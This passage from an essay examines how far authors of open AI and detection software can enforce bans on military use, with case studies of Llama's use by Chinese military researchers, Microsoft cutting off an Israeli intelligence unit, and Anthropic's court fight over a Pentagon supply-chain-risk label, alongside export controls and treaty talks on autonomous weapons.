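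A contributor might prefer to sue a foreign army in an American court. But American copyright generally does not cover copies made entirely abroad, and the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from most suits. The main exception is for commercial activity. A foreign ministry that buys a licence in the United States and then doesn't pay has engaged in commercial activity, but putting a downloaded detector on attack drones looks much more like a sovereign act. Even if the contributor won, the Act would prevent her from seizing the state's military property to collect what it owed her.

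A hostile state can also change its own law. In March 2022, Russia set compensation at zero for patent owners from "unfriendly" countries when it used their inventions without consent. The decree did not cover copyright, but an American author who asked a Russian court to ground Russian drones would have little reason to expect better treatment.

Her most promising target is a private company that also does business in another country. If a firm supplies a foreign army but also sells surveying drones in Germany, she could ask a German court to block its German sales of drones that contain her code. That would put pressure on the firm, but the army would keep the drones it already had.

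### A file that nobody can recall

Meta's experience with Llama shows how little a company can do after releasing a model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at an academy of China's military, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence and operational questions. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters could not confirm how capable the chatbot was. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said the Chinese military had no permission to use its models.

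The researchers had named Llama in a published paper, so Meta had unusually little left to do to detect and prove that they had used it. But Meta had no realistic way to make the Chinese military delete the file. Closing an account would not have helped either, because a downloaded model runs without any contact with Meta.

Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. This did not excuse the Chinese researchers for ignoring the terms, and Meta could still object that the Chinese military lacked permission. But it could no longer present the restriction as an objection to all military use.

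### A service that its owner can switch off

Microsoft had more power over an Israeli military intelligence unit because the unit was using Microsoft's computers. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and in September it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, which it could do without a court order.

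Microsoft said it had examined its own business records rather than the unit's stored data. Although the unit was a paying customer, Microsoft had needed journalists to alert it to the surveillance. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could stop supporting the surveillance but could not end it, and it continued to provide other services to the Israeli military.

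A state can try to take away a supplier's power to switch off a service. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes such a case involving the AI company Anthropic. Its contract terms for national security customers forbade using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. It refused, and in March he designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

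On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" to shut Claude down. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". By this reasoning, a supplier has power over a customer that depends on its updates, even if it cannot reach the copy the customer is running. An army that downloads a public detector also loses future updates if the author stops work, but it can hire somebody else to write them.

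The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without having a bad motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

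One of the Pentagon's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. An official said this raised doubts about whether the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. If asking how an army uses its product can make a supplier look unreliable, the supplier may lose the contract before it has anything to enforce.

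Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin struck down a parallel designation in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. The Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim in its own case, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The California ruling did not remove the Washington designation, which was made under a different law.

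On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, treated the request as still undecided on 20 November. Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September, without waiting for the courts to settle the dispute. A presidential memorandum in June had also barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if American forces depend on it. A company that supplies such a model may still decline the next contract, but it can't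 lawfully enforce its terms by turning the model off in the middle of an operation.

The government can reasonably argue that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights a war. Soldiers could also die if a supplier cut off a system during a battle because it disagreed with an order. These are good reasons to forbid sudden shutdowns, and perhaps to avoid suppliers that might attempt them. They are weaker reasons to punish a company that states its limits before signing, since the government can buy from another supplier.

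Governments can also order a hosted service to be shut off. Constantin reports that in June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and that developers in India lost access overnight. An allied army may therefore prefer a released file because no one can shut it off remotely, which is also why its author can't control it.

### Export controls

A contributor who can't enforce her own terms may hope the government will keep her work away from foreign armies. Export controls do this for many weapons and for some civilian goods with military uses. But American rules largely exempt software that its author has published without restricting further distribution. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 states, has a similar exemption. Under its definition, software can count as public despite copyright restrictions, so a detector can be exempt even if its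 licence bans use in weapons.

Oddly, the exemption can favor open release over vetted sharing. If the creator of a pedestrian dataset gives it only to people she has vetted, she has not published it in this sense, and she may have to check export rules before sending it abroad. She probably needs no permission to post it for everyone, including the armies she is worried about.

There are good reasons to exempt files that are already public. Controlling a file that anyone can download would burden honest researchers without doing much to stop a foreign army. Publishing code is also a form of speech, as Daniel Bernstein argued in the 1990s when he challenged American restrictions on publishing encryption software. In January 2025, the American government issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced AI models, but exempted models whose weights were already public. The next administration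 announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

Export controls are more useful further down the supply chain. A weapons firm does not publish the detector it has trained on tanks, so a government can require a licence to export it. American rules also forbid US citizens to support certain military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, even when the item is otherwise exempt. An American maintainer might therefore be free to publish a tracker but not to help one of those users install it.

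Lin and Moon argue that software makes even these controls easier to evade. A drone could leave the country as a surveying aircraft and become a weapon through a software update. Physical goods are easier to stop at a border, but some still get through, such as the Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U drone.

### The treaty talks

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the states that joined it, which a private licence cannot do. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

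Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons.

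Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker during the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

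Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have a deadline and a text to produce, but any member can still block a binding result in 2028. A contributor who opposes autonomous weapons still has no general ban to cite.

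States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty forbids its members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits, and requires them to punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had similar terms, an engineer who knowingly tuned a detector for a forbidden weapon could face prosecution. The effect on someone who only published a general-purpose library would depend on how broadly governments interpreted "assist".

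The same comparison shows the limits of a treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check. An inspector can find a buried mine, but a drone that now waits for its operator's approval may need only a software update to attack without it.

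### What an unenforceable ban is worth

Many moral duties exist without a court to enforce them. If a woman lends her neighbour a van on condition that he doesn't use it to move stolen goods, he wrongs her by using it that way, even if she never finds out. An army that reads an author's terms and ignores them wrongs the author in a similar way. This wrong is trivial compared with killing a family, but it is separate, and the army commits it even if it never fires at anyone unlawfully.

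Ignoring her terms might sometimes be justified. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does the right thing but owes the owner compensation. A country fighting off an invasion could make the same argument for using a detector without permission if it had no good alternative. Section 1498 is similar in that the government takes what it wants and pays afterwards, but the law does not require an emergency. The Navy faced no emergency when it put a graphics viewer on 429,000 computers.

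A stated ban also gives people inside an organisation something to cite. An engineer at a weapons firm who reads the licence can't claim that the author agreed to the use, and one who already has doubts can show it to her manager. Microsoft's terms similarly let journalists compare what Unit 8200 was doing with what Microsoft had promised to forbid, and Microsoft acted without waiting for a lawsuit. Lin and Moon report that an international panel on autonomous weapons suggested using such norm-setting instruments to supplement or even replace traditional regulation. The case for supplementing regulation is stronger, because a norm has little influence on a government that doesn't mind breaking it.

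A ban is good evidence of what the author wanted only if her later conduct is consistent with it. People have reason to believe she meant it if she investigates reports of misuse and refuses to help the users involved, but if she sells exceptions to any army that pays, the ban is mainly evidence that she wanted payment.

A ban can also give an author false confidence. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a park isn't excused by a note that forbids shooting people. When an author decides whether to publish, she should assume that the users she fears most will ignore her terms. A detector that helps rangers count seals poses little danger, so its author could reasonably publish it with or without a ban. A tracker that finds people hiding under trees is much more dangerous. Its author might do better to run it as a service for rescue teams she has checked, so that she can cut off a team that turns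 out to be working for a militia.
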